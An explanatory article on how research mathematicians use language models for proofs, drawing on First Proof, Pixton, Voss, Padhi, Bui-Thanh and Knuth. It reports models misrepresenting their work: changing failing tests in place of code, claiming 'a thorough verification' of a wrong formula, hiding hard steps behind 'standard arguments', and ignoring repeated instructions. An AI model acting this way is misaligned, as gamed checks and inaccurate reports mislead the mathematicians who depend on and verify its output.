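# How research mathematicians use large language models in proof work, and when the exchange resembles collaboration

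## Proof work, language models and what would make one a peer

Since the summer of 2025, research mathematicians have been taking open problems to large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, and some have published records of the exchanges. These range from a mathematician asking only for a reference or a tedious calculation to a model producing an entire proof, with mathematicians then working out why it holds.

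Mathematicians disagree about what to call the models they work with. Andrew Sutherland of MIT says in Scientific American's *Is AI on the precipice of revolutionizing math?* that models are now "useful research assistants". Johannes Schmitt of the Swiss Federal Institute of Technology Zurich calls them "good conversation partners" in Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived*. Terence Tao of UCLA, perhaps the best-known advocate of using them, considered them useful assistants but not peers in March 2026, according to OpenAI's *Terence Tao* (2026). Whether a model could be a peer depends on what mathematicians do for each other when they prove things together, and finished papers show little of that.

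### How a proof comes about

A proof is an argument that shows a statement must be true, given the definitions and results that mathematicians already accept. Euclid's proof that there are infinitely many primes is a short example. Multiplying together the primes in any finite list and adding one gives a number that leaves a remainder of one when divided by any of them, so no prime on the list divides it. But every whole number above one has a prime divisor, so at least one prime is not on the list.

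The statement about prime divisors is a *lemma*, a smaller result proved as a step towards a larger one. Students sometimes skip it and write that the new number must itself be prime. That is a *gap*, a step that does not follow from what precedes it, and in this case the step is also false. The first five numbers of this kind, starting with 2 + 1, 2 × 3 + 1 and 2 × 3 × 5 + 1, are prime, which might lead someone to *conjecture* (to suspect, without proof) that the pattern continues. The sixth, 30,031, equals 59 × 509, so it is a *counterexample*, a single object that refutes the conjecture. The lemma fills the gap, so the proof of Euclid's theorem still works.

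Research starts before the proof, with the choice of a question. In *First Proof*, Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues (2026) divide the work into selecting questions, building theories in which to answer them, and finding and proving the answers. They hold that most of what matters happens in the first two stages. Their example is Grigori Perelman's proof of the Poincaré conjecture, which needed William Thurston's new way of thinking about geometric objects and Richard Hamilton's new kind of dynamics. In *The fall of the theorem economy*, Bessis describes a theorem of his own that he knew was true and straightforward to prove from the moment he conceived it. The hard part was sensing that "something like" it should exist and finding the definitions that made it easy to express.

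In *The Future of Math Research in the Age of AI*, Kolda writes that an adviser's main job is to help a beginner choose a problem. She says her own collaborators argue with her about whether they are asking the right question and sometimes change her whole view of the subject.

The next step is to guess at an approach. A good colleague may know a technique from a neighboring field, or may know why the obvious idea fails, which can save months. Martin Hairer, one of the mathematicians behind *First Proof*, gave such a warning alongside the solution to his own question. A tempting heuristic points to the right answer, but he gives two reasons why it proves nothing as it stands.

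Once coauthors have a plan, they break it into lemmas and divide them up. Howlett (2026), in *First Proof is AI’s toughest math test yet. The results are mixed*, compares a lemma to the mini problem a mathematician might give a talented graduate student. The coauthors then look for flaws in each other's arguments, because first drafts nearly always have gaps.

Gaps can be hard to find even for someone who knows they are there. In one of the *First Proof* questions, Mohammed Abouzaid of Stanford asked whether one can always smooth a certain kind of surface built from flat faces. The best model attempts correctly smoothed the surface near each corner and then tried to fit the pieces together. Abouzaid could tell that something was missing because the argument never discussed whether the local choices were compatible, but in one attempt, locating the error took a careful reading. The model had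 chosen regions around the edges that did not overlap the regions around the corners, which is impossible because every edge ends at a corner. One can repair the argument, but doing so takes heavy computation. Paul Nelson of Aarhus University found a different fault. He had asked for a single object that works in every case, and some attempts built a new object for each case, an easier problem with a well-known solution. In some of those attempts, though not all, the model stated that it had solved a weaker problem.

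Writing up a proof also tests it, because a co-author who cannot follow a paragraph has often found a gap in it. The write-up also contains information beyond the proof's logic. Tao (2026), in *Mathematics in the age of AI*, observes that a human author's difficulties leave traces in the text, such as an apologetic remark or an unusually careful lemma, from which the reader can see where to slow down.

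A journal then sends the paper to referees, experts who had no part in the work. Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) used this procedure in *First Proof Second Batch* to grade proofs by AI systems. At least two referees rated each solution as essentially flawless, needing minor revisions (a few easily corrected errors), needing major revisions (a flaw that takes significant work to address), or rejected. The referees repeatedly found proofs that gave meticulous detail on the routine parts but covered the hardest step with a phrase such as "standard arguments", the reverse of what Tao describes in human drafts.

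Mathematicians continue to work on a result after a journal accepts it. If the proof is correct but opaque, they rework it until they can see why the result holds, which Tao calls *digestion*. Over years, the important results enter textbooks, often with a better proof than the original.

### The models and the tools

A language model is a program trained on a large body of text to produce answers word by word. A *session* is one continuous exchange between a person and a model, and a *transcript* is its written record. Transcripts are important evidence because a paper written afterwards rarely records who suggested what.

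An *agent* is a language model set up to carry out many steps by itself. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) describes one example, Google DeepMind's Aletheia, which takes a problem in ordinary language and then repeatedly generates, checks and corrects an argument, using web search and external calculation programs. The software around the model, which splits up the problem and calls one or more models many times, is called a *harness*. The same model can perform very differently in different harnesses.

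Two older kinds of software help with checking. A *computer algebra system* manipulates formulas exactly, so it can expand a huge polynomial without rounding or mistakes. The Ramanujan Machine project accepts derivations in Mathematica, Maple, SageMath and Magma, among others, provided the code shows the symbolic steps. *Lean* is a proof assistant, a language for writing proofs in which a small trusted program, the kernel, checks every step. The result is a *formal proof*, as opposed to one in ordinary prose. In *Formal Conjectures* (2026), a collection of problems for testing AI systems, a solution counts only if the kernel accepts the proof without forbidden axioms. This check confirms that the statement written in Lean has been proved, but that statement may differ from the one its writer intended.

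### From 2024 to December 2026

In September 2024 Tao tried o1, then a new OpenAI model, on difficult mathematics. In a post that Willison (2024) reproduced, he reported that o1 could reach a correct solution with plenty of hints and prodding but did not generate the key ideas. He compared the experience to advising "a mediocre, but not completely incompetent, graduate student". The phrase spread widely, and Tao soon complained, in an interview with *The Atlantic* that appears in UCLA Faculty Association's *Tao on AI* (2024), that people had misread it as a claim that o1 was generally equivalent to a graduate student. His remark describes a model that is now more than two years old. The olympiad results of July 2025 are also dated. Several models then solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. Unlike research questions, olympiad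 problems have known answers. Daniel Litt of the University of Toronto, whom Willison (2025) quotes, pointed out that contestants spend an average of an hour and a half on each problem, while good research takes months or years.

The First Proof challenge of February 2026 tested models on research questions instead of contest problems. Eleven mathematicians published ten questions from their own unpublished work, each with a human proof of roughly five pages or less, and kept the answers encrypted for about a week. In the team's own tests, the best public models solved two. *Our First Proof submissions* (OpenAI, 2026) presents five proofs from an unreleased model as likely correct. Google's Aletheia seems to have solved six, although experts disagreed about one of them. Howlett (2026), in *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future*, counts as many as eight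 problems solved, at least in part, by the two companies' systems. It is less clear how much the models did alone. The rules excluded human mathematical input, and Google said there had been none, but OpenAI's staff had suggested strategies worth retrying, asked for clarifications after experts commented, and picked the best of several attempts for some problems.

Later rounds removed that doubt because the organizers ran the systems themselves. On seven of ten new problems in June 2026, at least one system received a passing grade. In October, on a third set of ten, First Proof (2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra alone solved seven for $36 in total, that an academic harness called ProofCouncil solved nine for $1,888, and that every problem was solved by at least one system. The same month, OpenAI released results on 372 of the roughly 4,000 open problems it had posed to a model. *On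 mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that 42% of these results came with complete Lean proofs.

As of December 2026, a model can often supply a proof of a research-level statement that somebody else has formulated, though results are uneven. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) chose 68 open problems for their interest and difficulty and gave five models $300 per problem to settle each one in Lean. GPT-6 Astra solved 3% and the others solved none. Citation and exposition also lag. The October referees found adequate citations in only four of GPT-6 Astra's ten solutions. Proving a well-posed statement is only one of the stages at which mathematicians help each other, so being able to do it does not by itself settle whether the exchange is collaboration.

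### Six questions to put to every case

1. Who framed the problem?
2. Who supplied the step without which the proof fails?
3. Did the model object with reasons, and was it right?
4. Did corrections hold for the rest of the session?
5. Who checked the result, and how?
6. Who can explain it and answer for it?

These questions are provisional and don't form an established test. Philosophers have fuller accounts of what makes work joint, and there is no set number of favorable answers at which a tool becomes a peer. The questions are still useful for comparing cases that otherwise have little in common.

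People formulated all ten problems in each round of First Proof, so a high score there is no evidence that a model can choose a question worth asking. Some cases are less clear. Quanta describes how five mathematicians used AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that writes and improves programs, to search for permutations for which a certain quantity is large. When they studied the program it produced, they noticed enormous hypercubes (cubes in higher dimensions) that nobody had asked for. AlphaEvolve produced the structure, but the mathematicians recognized that it was interesting.

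It can be just as hard to say who contributed the decisive step. Ravi Vakil of Stanford and his colleagues gave Google's systems a simple case of a problem in algebraic geometry, and the proof they got back was so clear that they could see how the general argument should go. They sketched that argument and the model filled in the details. "Who is that idea due to?" Vakil asked. Sometimes the idea comes from a third party. The best model solution to Kolda's First Proof question was better than her own solution and used an idea she had not seen. She searched for the idea and found it in an existing paper, which the model had not cited.

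Objections deserve a separate question because agreement is easy to give and shows little. Ernest Ryu, then at UCLA, used models to help prepare lecture notes and found that they sometimes caught an error in his reasoning, occasionally a major one. Such an objection, whether from a model or a colleague, is valuable because it gives a reason that one can check. Checking a wrong objection takes time, so it matters how often the model was right. It also matters whether the model repeats mistakes it has admitted. A colleague usually does not, but Kolda has seen a model misrepresent what it had done, apologize, and do it again. Readers need a reasonably full transcript to tell whether that happened.

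Checking a proof and explaining it are separate requirements. An AI system called Aristotle solved problem 728 on a list of questions left by Paul Erdős, producing a proof in Lean. The formal proof gave good grounds for confidence but was hard to read. *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026) presents a version in ordinary prose. ChatGPT supplied much of the wording, and the human author checked the paper by hand to the standard of a journal submission. Tao's rule of thumb is that authors should not publish a result unless they can give a clear, expert-level talk on it, and he would treat a proof that no human can explain as incomplete even after formal verification. Someone also has to take responsibility when a result turns out to be wrong. OpenAI at first believed that a sixth First Proof solution, its answer to Nelson's question, was correct. The company withdrew its endorsement after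 the official commentary and further analysis by other mathematicians.

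## Everyday use: searching the literature, proving routine lemmas and tidying drafts

Many mathematicians who use language models give them small jobs within a larger project. Understanding AI's *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them* draws on interviews with more than 20 mathematicians at the International Congress of Mathematicians in July 2026. They most often mentioned using models to learn about techniques from unfamiliar parts of the literature. Vasiliy Neckrasov, a graduate student at Brandeis University, said that this once meant reading a 500-page textbook without knowing whether it would help with his problem, but now a model points him to the results he needs. AI tools have also helped mathematicians mark about 100 of Erdős's problems as solved, and Scientific American describes most of that help as a kind of literature search.

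An article in Nature reports that many mathematicians also use models to proofread their own text, although the models miss many errors and report some that don't exist. In *Some late-night thoughts on AI and the future of research in mathematics*, Baker (2026) says he has had a model proofread drafts of papers and midterm exams, and also lists more ambitious uses, such as proving new theorems.

Task-by-task assessments are harder to find, but Aaron Pixton of the University of Michigan has written two, a year apart.

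### Aaron Pixton's reports of 2025 and 2026

In *Large Language Models in Math* (2025), Pixton sorted his uses of these models into helpful and unhelpful ones. He reassessed those uses in a second report with the same title (2026).

| Task | August 2025 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Writing code to test examples | Helpful | Helpful, including follow-up requests |
| Searching the literature | Helpful for finding papers | Helpful as a starting point |
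| LaTeX (typesetting) and diagrams | Helpful | Helpful, now for whole sets of slides |
| Explaining papers | Unhelpful | Still poor |
| Finding mathematical errors | Not useful | Good at quick checks of his own statements |
| Finding proofs | Unhelpful | Not particularly useful, with an occasional good observation |

His rule in 2025 was that a model is most useful where its output is easy to check. He could run a program on small cases he had already worked out by hand, and he could compile a diagram and look at it. Literature search results are also easy to check, because he reads the papers himself. At the time he was thinking about the spanning trees of a network, which are the sets of links that join all its points without forming a loop. A triangle, for example, has three. His work in algebraic geometry suggested that every connected network should come with a natural space of polynomials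 whose dimension is the number of its spanning trees. That idea is hard to search for by keyword, but a model suggested a few papers that contained what he wanted.

Proofs are much harder to check. Pixton wrote that the likely errors in a human proof are at a few points where the author asserts something important without fully justifying it, whereas any line of a model's proof might be wrong. His example was a proof that treated odd and even values of a whole number n separately. Partway through the even case, the model wrote "Since n/2 is odd". But half of an even number can itself be even, as when n is 4 or 8, so the proof left out every multiple of 4.

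A reader can easily miss this because the phrase looks like a consequence of n being even, though Lean would have rejected the step. Pixton said the models often add an unfounded assumption that makes the problem trivial.

The example is from August 2025, and the models have improved a lot since then. In the 2026 report, Pixton describes asking a model to prove a statement using an approach he suggested. The answer had four substantial steps. The first contained a small observation he had not made. Each of the other three relied on a believable lemma with a sketchy or incorrect justification. He spent a few days trying to understand the lemmas and get the model to repair them, then gave up and found a better argument to replace all three. He concluded that he would have done better to take the observation and ignore the rest.

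His use of models for checking did change. In 2025 he found that a model's answers failed after one or two follow-up questions. By 2026 he was regularly describing to a model a statement he did not fully understand and asking whether he had missed something simple. One such statement was that any convex polytope (a polygon or its analogue in higher dimensions) can be cut into triangles or their analogues without adding corners. He strongly suspected that there was a standard argument but had forgotten it.

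If the model finds a counterexample or a short proof, he can see that at a glance. If it produces a long argument, he has to check it himself, which may not be worth it. A serious answer can take up to three hours, so he tends to ask before a break. Writing out the question is often enough to clear up the confusion.

Even so, Pixton doubts that models speed up his research by more than about 15%. Coding and searching never took much of his time, and the main bottleneck is his own understanding. If those chores took a tenth of someone's working week, eliminating them would speed up the work by only about 11%.

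His verdict on proofs may already be out of date, because he wrote it two months before GPT-6 Astra did well in First Proof's October round. But that round's problems were precise statements, while many of his are requests such as finding a good formula for something, which he says models handle less well. He also thinks that famous successes hide a low success rate on problems people have reason to believe are hard. Astra's poor results on Adamczewski and Bloom's Erdős problems fit this view.

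### A missing lemma in an old draft

In January 2026 Jochen Voss, a lecturer in statistics at the University of Leeds, tried using AI on a research proof for the first time. *Maths with Claude* (Voss, 2026) describes how he gave Claude Opus 4.5 the notes for an unfinished paper. The model found several typos, including a ≤ that should have been a ≥. Voss then turned to a lemma he had not managed to prove.

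The lemma concerns a list of weights in decreasing order and a fixed positive number δ. For any selection of weights, let T be their sum plus δ, and multiply the factors 1 − w/T for all selected weights w. Voss wanted to show that the smallest product always comes from taking the first few weights on the list. With δ = 1 and weights 3 and 1, for example, the first weight alone gives 0.25, the second alone gives 0.5, and the two together give 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32.

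Voss planned to turn any selection into one of this form step by step, lowering the product each time. Every kind of step he had tried either sometimes raised the product or was hard to analyze. He asked the model for ten ideas and had it write programs to look for counterexamples. The programs found some for all ten. They kept adding ideas, but only two of the 24 in total survived. The model's most useful contribution was a new type of rule that derives two selections from the current one, where the conjecture is only that at least one of them is better. For example, if the current selection is the first and fourth weights, one new selection drops the fourth and the other adds the second. The search took less than two hours, and Voss thinks it would have taken him hours or days alone.

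The model then tried to prove one of the surviving rules but made no progress. Voss suggested treating the product as a function of one added element. Within about five minutes, the model found a correct proof using the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, a standard result about sums.

One version of the argument replaces the last selected weight with a variable weight x and keeps the other k fixed. Where the product's derivative in x is zero, so is that of its logarithm, which means that the numbers 1/(T − w), one for each of the k fixed weights w, add up to (k + 1)/T. By Cauchy–Schwarz, their squares add up to at least (k + 1)²/(kT²), which is more than (k + 1)/T². This makes the second derivative of the logarithm negative, so every such point is a local maximum, and the product's smallest value on any interval is at one of the ends. Setting x to zero drops the weight, and setting it to an earlier,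 unselected weight swaps that one in. The original value lies between the two, so at least one of these changes gives a product no larger than before. Repeating the step leads to the first few weights on the list.

For this proof, the model supplied the two-selection rule and the inequality, and Voss supplied the function that made the inequality usable. He thinks he would eventually have found the rest himself, and he writes that the process needed human guidance "at the critical moments". Afterwards, Voss and the model tidied the proof. When Voss noticed that the letter k stood for two different quantities, the model changed it to ℓ for one of them.

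Robert Lipshitz's guide, *Claude Code for the Working Mathematician* (2026), recommends models mainly for this sort of tidying. Lipshitz compares Claude to a good-natured graduate student who is not especially hardworking or talented, but admits this is unfair because Claude tracks plus and minus signs through a paper more accurately than he does. He would not trust it with a nontrivial proof. When its code fails a test, it often changes the test instead of fixing the code.

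### Kearns and Roth's summer project

Michael Kearns and Aaron Roth, who study the theory of machine learning, let a model do much more of the writing. In Amazon Science's *How AI is changing the nature of mathematical research*, they describe producing a 50-page paper in three weeks in summer 2025, which would normally have taken months. They sketched the arguments, and the model turned the sketches into formal statements and proofs.

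*Networked Information Aggregation via Machine Learning* (Kearns, Roth and Ryu, 2025) studies when a program in a chain of learning programs will predict as well as one that sees all the data. Each program in the chain sees only some of the data, along with the previous program's prediction. A short chain can fail badly. Suppose the target is the sum of two numbers, the first of which, by itself, is unrelated to the target. A program that sees only the first number can't make a useful prediction, so the next program learns nothing from it.

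Kearns and Roth's prompt for the main theorem already contained the idea of the proof. Errors never increase along the chain, so a long enough chain must include a long stretch where they barely fall. The predictions in that stretch are nearly identical. Each makes good use of the part of the data its own program can see, so, because they are so similar, each must also make good use of the parts the other programs in the stretch can see. The tool had to turn this into definitions and inequalities. Without being asked, it also proved a simple lemma that they had not known and that shortened their argument.

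They compare the experience to working with "a smart, broadly educated but occasionally error-prone colleague". In early 2026 they estimated that the proofs were right perhaps three-quarters of the time. This is useful to an expert who can find the errors and ask for repairs, but uncorrected errors accumulate. If errors occurred independently, an argument that relied on five such proofs would be sound less than a quarter of the time.

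In other ways the tool was unlike a colleague. After finishing one small result, it kept proposing to return to the subject for days afterward, although the researchers repeatedly told it not to. It could write complicated working code quickly, then get stuck for hours on printing the number of a loop. Like many papers now, this one includes a statement on whether and how the authors used AI. The statement names Gemini 2.5 Pro and limits its role to code and lemmas, under detailed instructions.

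### Checking and learning

Students may not be able to spot a model's mistakes. In *Use of AI in mathematical research*, a guide for young mathematicians, Pavel Etingof of MIT (2026) tells them to "keep abreast" of the mathematics in anything they discuss with a model. He says they should check every step they use, rewrite it in their own way and be able to explain it on the spot. In May 2026 he warned that models still produced arguments with absurd hidden assumptions, such as that all odd numbers are prime.

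To avoid wasting time on bad proofs, he suggests that the student give the output to a second model, express skepticism, and pass its objections back to the first. This continues until the first model retracts the proof or both models rate it correct. Only then should the student read it. The procedure can filter out bad proofs but proves little by itself, because models can share training data and make the same kinds of mistakes. References need separate checking, since a model may invent a paper or guess at the contents of one it could not open.

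Etingof also wants students to try a problem before asking for help, and to ask for hints before solutions. He compares using a model for an adviser's exercises to training for a marathon on a motorcycle. Kearns and Roth share this worry because, they argue, doctoral students acquire judgment by struggling through technical details and need that judgment to use the tools well. Kearns and Roth recommend that junior researchers write some papers without AI, even when using it would be faster.

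This advice limits how much time a model can save. A mathematician who has to understand every step saves time mostly on work that needs little understanding, which is roughly what Pixton found.

### Why most of this looks like tool use

In each of these projects a person framed the problem, checked the result and could take responsibility for it. The mathematicians could also discard anything the model produced. Pixton dropped three lemmas without having to justify it to anyone, whereas a coauthor would have expected a reason. Neckrasov, who also asks models to fill gaps in proofs, has the project and its methods in mind before he starts. "I want it just to work on my ideas," he told Understanding AI.

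It is less clear that the decisive step came from a human. Voss's proof comes closest to joint work because it needed ideas from both human and AI. Kearns and Roth say AI has since contributed ideas crucial to some of their papers, so they no longer use it only to write out sketches.

Lipshitz reports that in the vast majority of his recent disagreements with Claude about a sign, he eventually decided that Claude was right. He also reports that recent models maintain their position on factual points when challenged, but adds that this may be specific to his papers. Disagreements about signs are also easy to settle, and the accounts contain little about models objecting to a whole approach.

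They also don't show how reliably a model sticks to a correction. The tool's repeated return to a finished topic is a bad sign, but it is only one anecdote. A few mathematicians have kept systematic logs of a model's errors, which are better evidence.

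## Long guided sessions that record the model's errors

Some of a model's mistakes become visible only when a project lasts long enough for them to recur. Three accounts from 2026 list the errors along with the results and usually explain how someone caught them. The work they describe took between an hour and two months.

### Padhi's five combinatorics problems

Doron Zeilberger of Rutgers University and his collaborators have posed many concrete challenge problems, often promising a donation in the solver's honor. In *Solutions to Five Challenge Problems in Enumerative and Algorithmic Combinatorics*, Padhi (2026) reports solving five of them and making partial progress on two more over two months of conversations with Claude.

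Claude produced the mathematical ideas, the proofs and all the code. Padhi chose the problems, ran every computation, decided when to abandon an approach and looked for errors. Padhi's mathematical training consisted of one university course in multivariable calculus, which is not much preparation for judging the proofs by reading them. The project relied instead on a checking protocol, and Padhi adopted each part of it after an error that it would have prevented:

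1. Compare every derivation, as early as possible, with a value known from an independent source. Checking a construction against itself, or against another that shares its assumptions, does not count.
2. Before using a new program on an open problem, run it on a solved one and require exact agreement.
3. When a search finds nothing, count the candidates it had before it compared them with the data. If there were none, the search was too small. If there were some and they all failed, the problem's formulation is wrong.
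4. Where a test could succeed for the wrong reason, also run a variant that ought to fail.
5. Where possible, compute a result twice, by methods that share no machinery.
6. Label each claim as proved, machine-verified (confirmed symbolically or by exact arithmetic over a stated range) or supported (a pattern that fits the data so far).

Some of these checks took very little effort. In one problem, Claude had simplified a count of permutations in five stages and checked each stage only against the one before. A 20-line script compared the final result with seven known values, and all seven matched. The answer to another problem was a number with 8,367 digits. As a check, the new program reproduced the corresponding number for an easier version in under three minutes. An earlier researcher had needed 35.9 hours to compute that number.

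Claude also got stuck in loops that lasted for hours. It would meet an obstacle, then propose a new approach that contained the same obstacle in different notation. Padhi broke these loops by asking what would show each new approach to be wrong, and by having Claude keep a list of the approaches it had ruled out. One loop ended only when a calculation showed that every version of the idea needed about 70,000 unknowns. The solver had taken 29 minutes with 2,478 unknowns, and its running time grew with the cube of the number of unknowns, so the full calculation would have taken more than a year.

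### Errors in the combinatorics project

Padhi's catalog is a sample of the errors, and several entries are ordinary programming faults. One program cut fractions down to whole numbers, so a correct formula that contained halves failed its test. Another used a wrong limit that corrupted a sequence from about the 104th term onward, so only a test on the whole sequence exposed the fault. Other programs were wasteful. One tried to compute twelve coefficients when it needed only six, and never finished. Another repeated a slow step for every column of a table, and restructuring it cut the running time from 47 seconds to under one.

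A more deceptive fault made a program report that a problem had no solution. Much of the project involved looking for recurrences, rules that give each term of a sequence from earlier ones. A program can find one by searching for a combination of columns of numbers that adds up to zero. For the sequence 1, 2, 4, 8, the columns are (1, 2, 4) and (2, 4, 8). Twice the first column minus the second is zero, so each term is double the one before. If small errors change every entry, the columns almost certainly have no such combination, even though the sequence has a recurrence. Claude's code had used floating-point division, which rounds its results, where the calculation needed exact values. The solver therefore found nothing however large the search became, just as it would have if no solution existed. Starting with a solved problem is a good way to catch this fault, because the program would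 find nothing there either.

Padhi draws the clearest lesson from Chomp, a game on a rectangular bar of squares. A player picks a square and removes it along with everything below it and to its right. Whoever has to take the top-left square loses. A shape is lost if the player about to move will lose against best play. Some shapes have three full rows of b squares above a tail of q rows with one square each. For each b, at most one tail length q makes such a shape lost. If two lengths did, a player facing the longer tail could cut it down to the shorter one and leave the opponent in a lost position, so the longer shape would not be lost.

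For b from 2 to 6, that tail length is 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9, which fits the rule q = 2b − 3. For b = 7 the rule gives 11, but the computed value is 12. With a tail of 11, the player about to move can win by taking the last square of the third row, which leaves rows of 7, 7 and 6 squares above the tail. The computer search shows that the player who faces this shape loses. A similar rule for four full rows, q = 3b − 5, also holds for b from 2 to 6 and fails at 7. Padhi reports that Claude presented patterns with five confirmations as confidently as identities it had verified symbolically.

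Two entries concern the mathematics itself. In one, a sign error in handling an exponential factor spoiled two days of output. The discrepancy was exactly twice a known boundary term, the part that integration by parts leaves at the ends of the range. Adding a term instead of subtracting it changes the total by twice that term, so the size of the discrepancy suggested a sign error. In the other, Claude split a sequence into two parts by a correct method, but the next operation worked only on polynomials, and the parts were not polynomials. Padhi found this kind of error particularly hard to detect because the mathematics was right but misapplied.

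Padhi also estimated one constant by extrapolating from the first 110 terms of a sequence and got 0.5212860373. The estimates had seemed to converge, but the eighth digit was wrong. A recalculation with 500 terms gave 0.52128605909, and a second extrapolation method based on different assumptions gave a matching value.

According to Padhi, comparison with independently known values caught every error in the catalog, and inspection caught none, partly because of who was inspecting. An error that didn't change the numbers could therefore go unnoticed, and at least one did. In an appendix, Padhi dismisses 18,806 − (−2,100) as the wrong combination for a certain count of permutations, but it equals 20,906, which is the correct count.

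The protocol is most convincing for results that a computer can settle, such as the finding that a 10 × 42 Chomp bar has exactly three winning first moves. Earlier searches had found bars with at most two. Two runs over different sets of positions and a separately written program all agreed on the new result. The protocol is less convincing for the proof of two conjectures about growth rates. That proof adapts published arguments about random walks to a new setting and cites three parts of them instead of writing them out. Good numerical agreement makes the conclusion plausible, but a specialist would still have to check that the cited arguments hold in the new setting.

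### Bui-Thanh's error bounds for Hermite quadrature

*The AI Research Assistant* (Bui-Thanh, 2026) describes a project that two of Bui-Thanh's students at the University of Texas at Austin began without AI. They spent about ten weeks on a question about estimating integrals, solved two cases and got stuck on the algebra of the general case. In December 2025 Bui-Thanh, a professor of engineering who could check proofs himself, took the problem to Claude and ChatGPT.

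Quadrature means estimating an integral from a few values of the function. The trapezoidal rule uses the values at the two ends of an interval, and Hermite quadrature also uses derivatives there. With first derivatives only, the estimate for the integral of f from a to b is

(b − a)/2 × [f(a) + f(b)] + (b − a)²/12 × [f′(a) − f′(b)].

*From an Elementary Proof of Error Representation for Hermite Quadrature* (Bui-Thanh, Villatoro and Krishnanunni, 2026) compares the trapezoidal and Hermite rules on the integral of x² sin x from 0 to π, which is about 5.87. The trapezoidal rule gives 0. The Hermite rule gives about 8.12, which is closer but still too high by about 2.25.

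The classical formula for the error of this rule involves the function's fourth derivative. In general, the error formula for a rule that uses the function and its first n − 1 derivatives at each end involves the 2nth derivative. Bui-Thanh wanted a formula that involved only the nth derivative, so that it would apply to less smooth functions.

His idea was to integrate by parts backwards. For n = 2, take any quadratic K whose second derivative is 1. Integrating by parts twice shows that the integral of f equals

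f(b)K′(b) − f(a)K′(a) − f′(b)K(b) + f′(a)K(a)

plus the integral of f″K. If K makes the four boundary terms match the Hermite rule, the remaining integral is exactly the error. The quadratic K(x) = (x − a)(x − b)/2 + (b − a)²/12 does this.

Matching the boundary terms gives four equations, but K has only two free coefficients. For general n there are 2n equations and n coefficients, so half the equations must follow from the others. Bui-Thanh asked an assistant to prove this and suggested that symmetry might be the reason. Its first proof assumed the symmetry it was supposed to establish. When he objected, it gave a second proof that assumed K was symmetric, which is not true in general. He explained why both attempts were circular and told it to combine the two formulas for the integral, and its third proof was correct.

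That proof uses polynomials of degree less than n. Their nth derivative is zero, so the remaining integral vanishes. The Hermite rule is also exact for them, so the two formulas must agree. For n = 2, taking f = 1 gives K′(b) − K′(a) = b − a, so once K′(a) has the right value, −(b − a)/2, K′(b) does too. Taking f = x − b then gives K(a) = K(b), so K(b) is right once K(a) is.

The assistants also made useful contributions that Bui-Thanh had not suggested. He had tried and failed to construct functions that would isolate each boundary term, and one assistant built them by multiplying a power of x − a by a function that equals 1 near a and 0 near b. While checking the students' general formula for repeated integration by parts, an assistant tested n = 3 unprompted and correctly reported that the formula was wrong. An assistant also observed that the integral of K is zero, which led to a better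 error bound. Bui-Thanh saw that he could therefore subtract any constant from f″ without changing the error. For eˣ between 0 and 1, f″ runs from 1 to about 2.72, so he could replace its maximum in the bound with half its range, about 0.86, which reduces the bound by a factor of 3.2.

Other answers were wrong but looked finished. An assistant that was asked to correct the students' general formula wrote "I've completed a thorough verification" and gave a formula with factorials missing from the boundary terms. Bui-Thanh found the error by checking the algebra, and the other assistant then supplied the correct formula. Earlier, an assistant had said one of the students' proofs was correct without showing any checking. The sudden praise made Bui-Thanh suspicious, so he asked the assistant to work through every step. The check was useful, and the proof was sound.

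A comparison with known cases exposed another mistake. One assistant had found a formula for a coefficient of K for general n and, without being asked, compared it with the cases already solved. It skipped this check for the next coefficient. When Bui-Thanh asked for it, the new formula didn't match the known cases, and the assistant argued that finding a simple formula was not tractable. He read the derivation, found a doubtful term and asked the assistant to recalculate, which produced a correct simple formula.

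He stopped after three such coefficients because the expressions kept getting longer. In the companion paper, Bui-Thanh and colleagues recognize the polynomials K as the classical Legendre polynomials, up to scaling. For every n, K is the nth derivative of (x − a)ⁿ(x − b)ⁿ divided by (2n)!. An assistant examining the coefficients one at a time had told Bui-Thanh that they did not appear to have a simple closed form.

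Bui-Thanh lists the study's limits himself. It covers one algebraic problem that suited the models, the models date from late 2025, and he chose to write about a project that succeeded.

### Knuth's problem and Claude's 31 explorations

Donald Knuth of Stanford came across the problem in *Claude's Cycles* (Knuth, 2026) while writing a future volume of *The Art of Computer Programming*. It starts with m³ points, each labeled by three numbers i, j and k between 0 and m − 1. Three arrows leave each point, and each raises a different one of the numbers by 1, with m − 1 going back to 0. A Hamiltonian cycle is a closed route along the arrows that visits every point exactly once. Knuth wanted a general way to divide all the arrows into three Hamiltonian cycles for every m greater than 2. He had solved the problem for m = 3, and his friend Filip Stappers had found solutions by computer for m from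 4 to 16.

Stappers gave the problem to Claude Opus 4.6 in Knuth's wording and told it to update a written log after every program it ran. Claude found a construction for odd m on its 31st exploration, about an hour into the session.

Claude first tried simple formulas and brute force, which failed. At exploration 15, it sorted the points into layers according to s, the remainder when i + j + k is divided by m, so that every arrow leads from one layer to the next. At exploration 20, a randomized search found a solution for m = 4, but by exploration 25 Claude had concluded that such searches would not yield a general construction. At exploration 27, it produced three separate Hamiltonian cycles that conflicted at only 3(m − 1) points, but at exploration 29 it showed that no repair of that type could work. Claude then returned to the solution from exploration 20 and noticed that the choice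 of arrow in each layer depended on just one of the three numbers. It used this pattern to write a program that gave correct cycles for m = 3, 5, 7, 9 and 11.

Stappers tested the program on all 50 odd values of m from 3 to 101, and Knuth wrote the proof that covers every odd m above 1. In the first cycle, while i = 0, most steps raise j, but a step raises k when s is 0 or m − 1. Every step moves to the next layer, so each round of m steps raises k by 2. With m = 5, the values of k in layer 0 are 3, 0, 2, 4 and 1, so the route reaches every point with i = 0 before i changes. If m were even, steps of 2 would miss half the values of k, and the argument would fail. Knuth handles the other values of i and the other two cycles similarly. He also shows that exactly 760 constructions of this general type work for all odd m, including the one Claude found.

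Kim Morrison, a member of the Lean community, had turned Knuth's argument into a formal proof by March 4, within a week of the note's first version. Knuth wrote that he was glad of this because he had been making more errors lately. In his appendix, a rule for the second cycle mistakenly has m + 1 where the program requires m − 1.

Stappers had to supervise Claude as it worked. He restarted it when it stopped on random errors, and lost some of its earlier results in the process. He also had to remind it to keep the log after every two or three programs, although he had originally told it to do so without exception.

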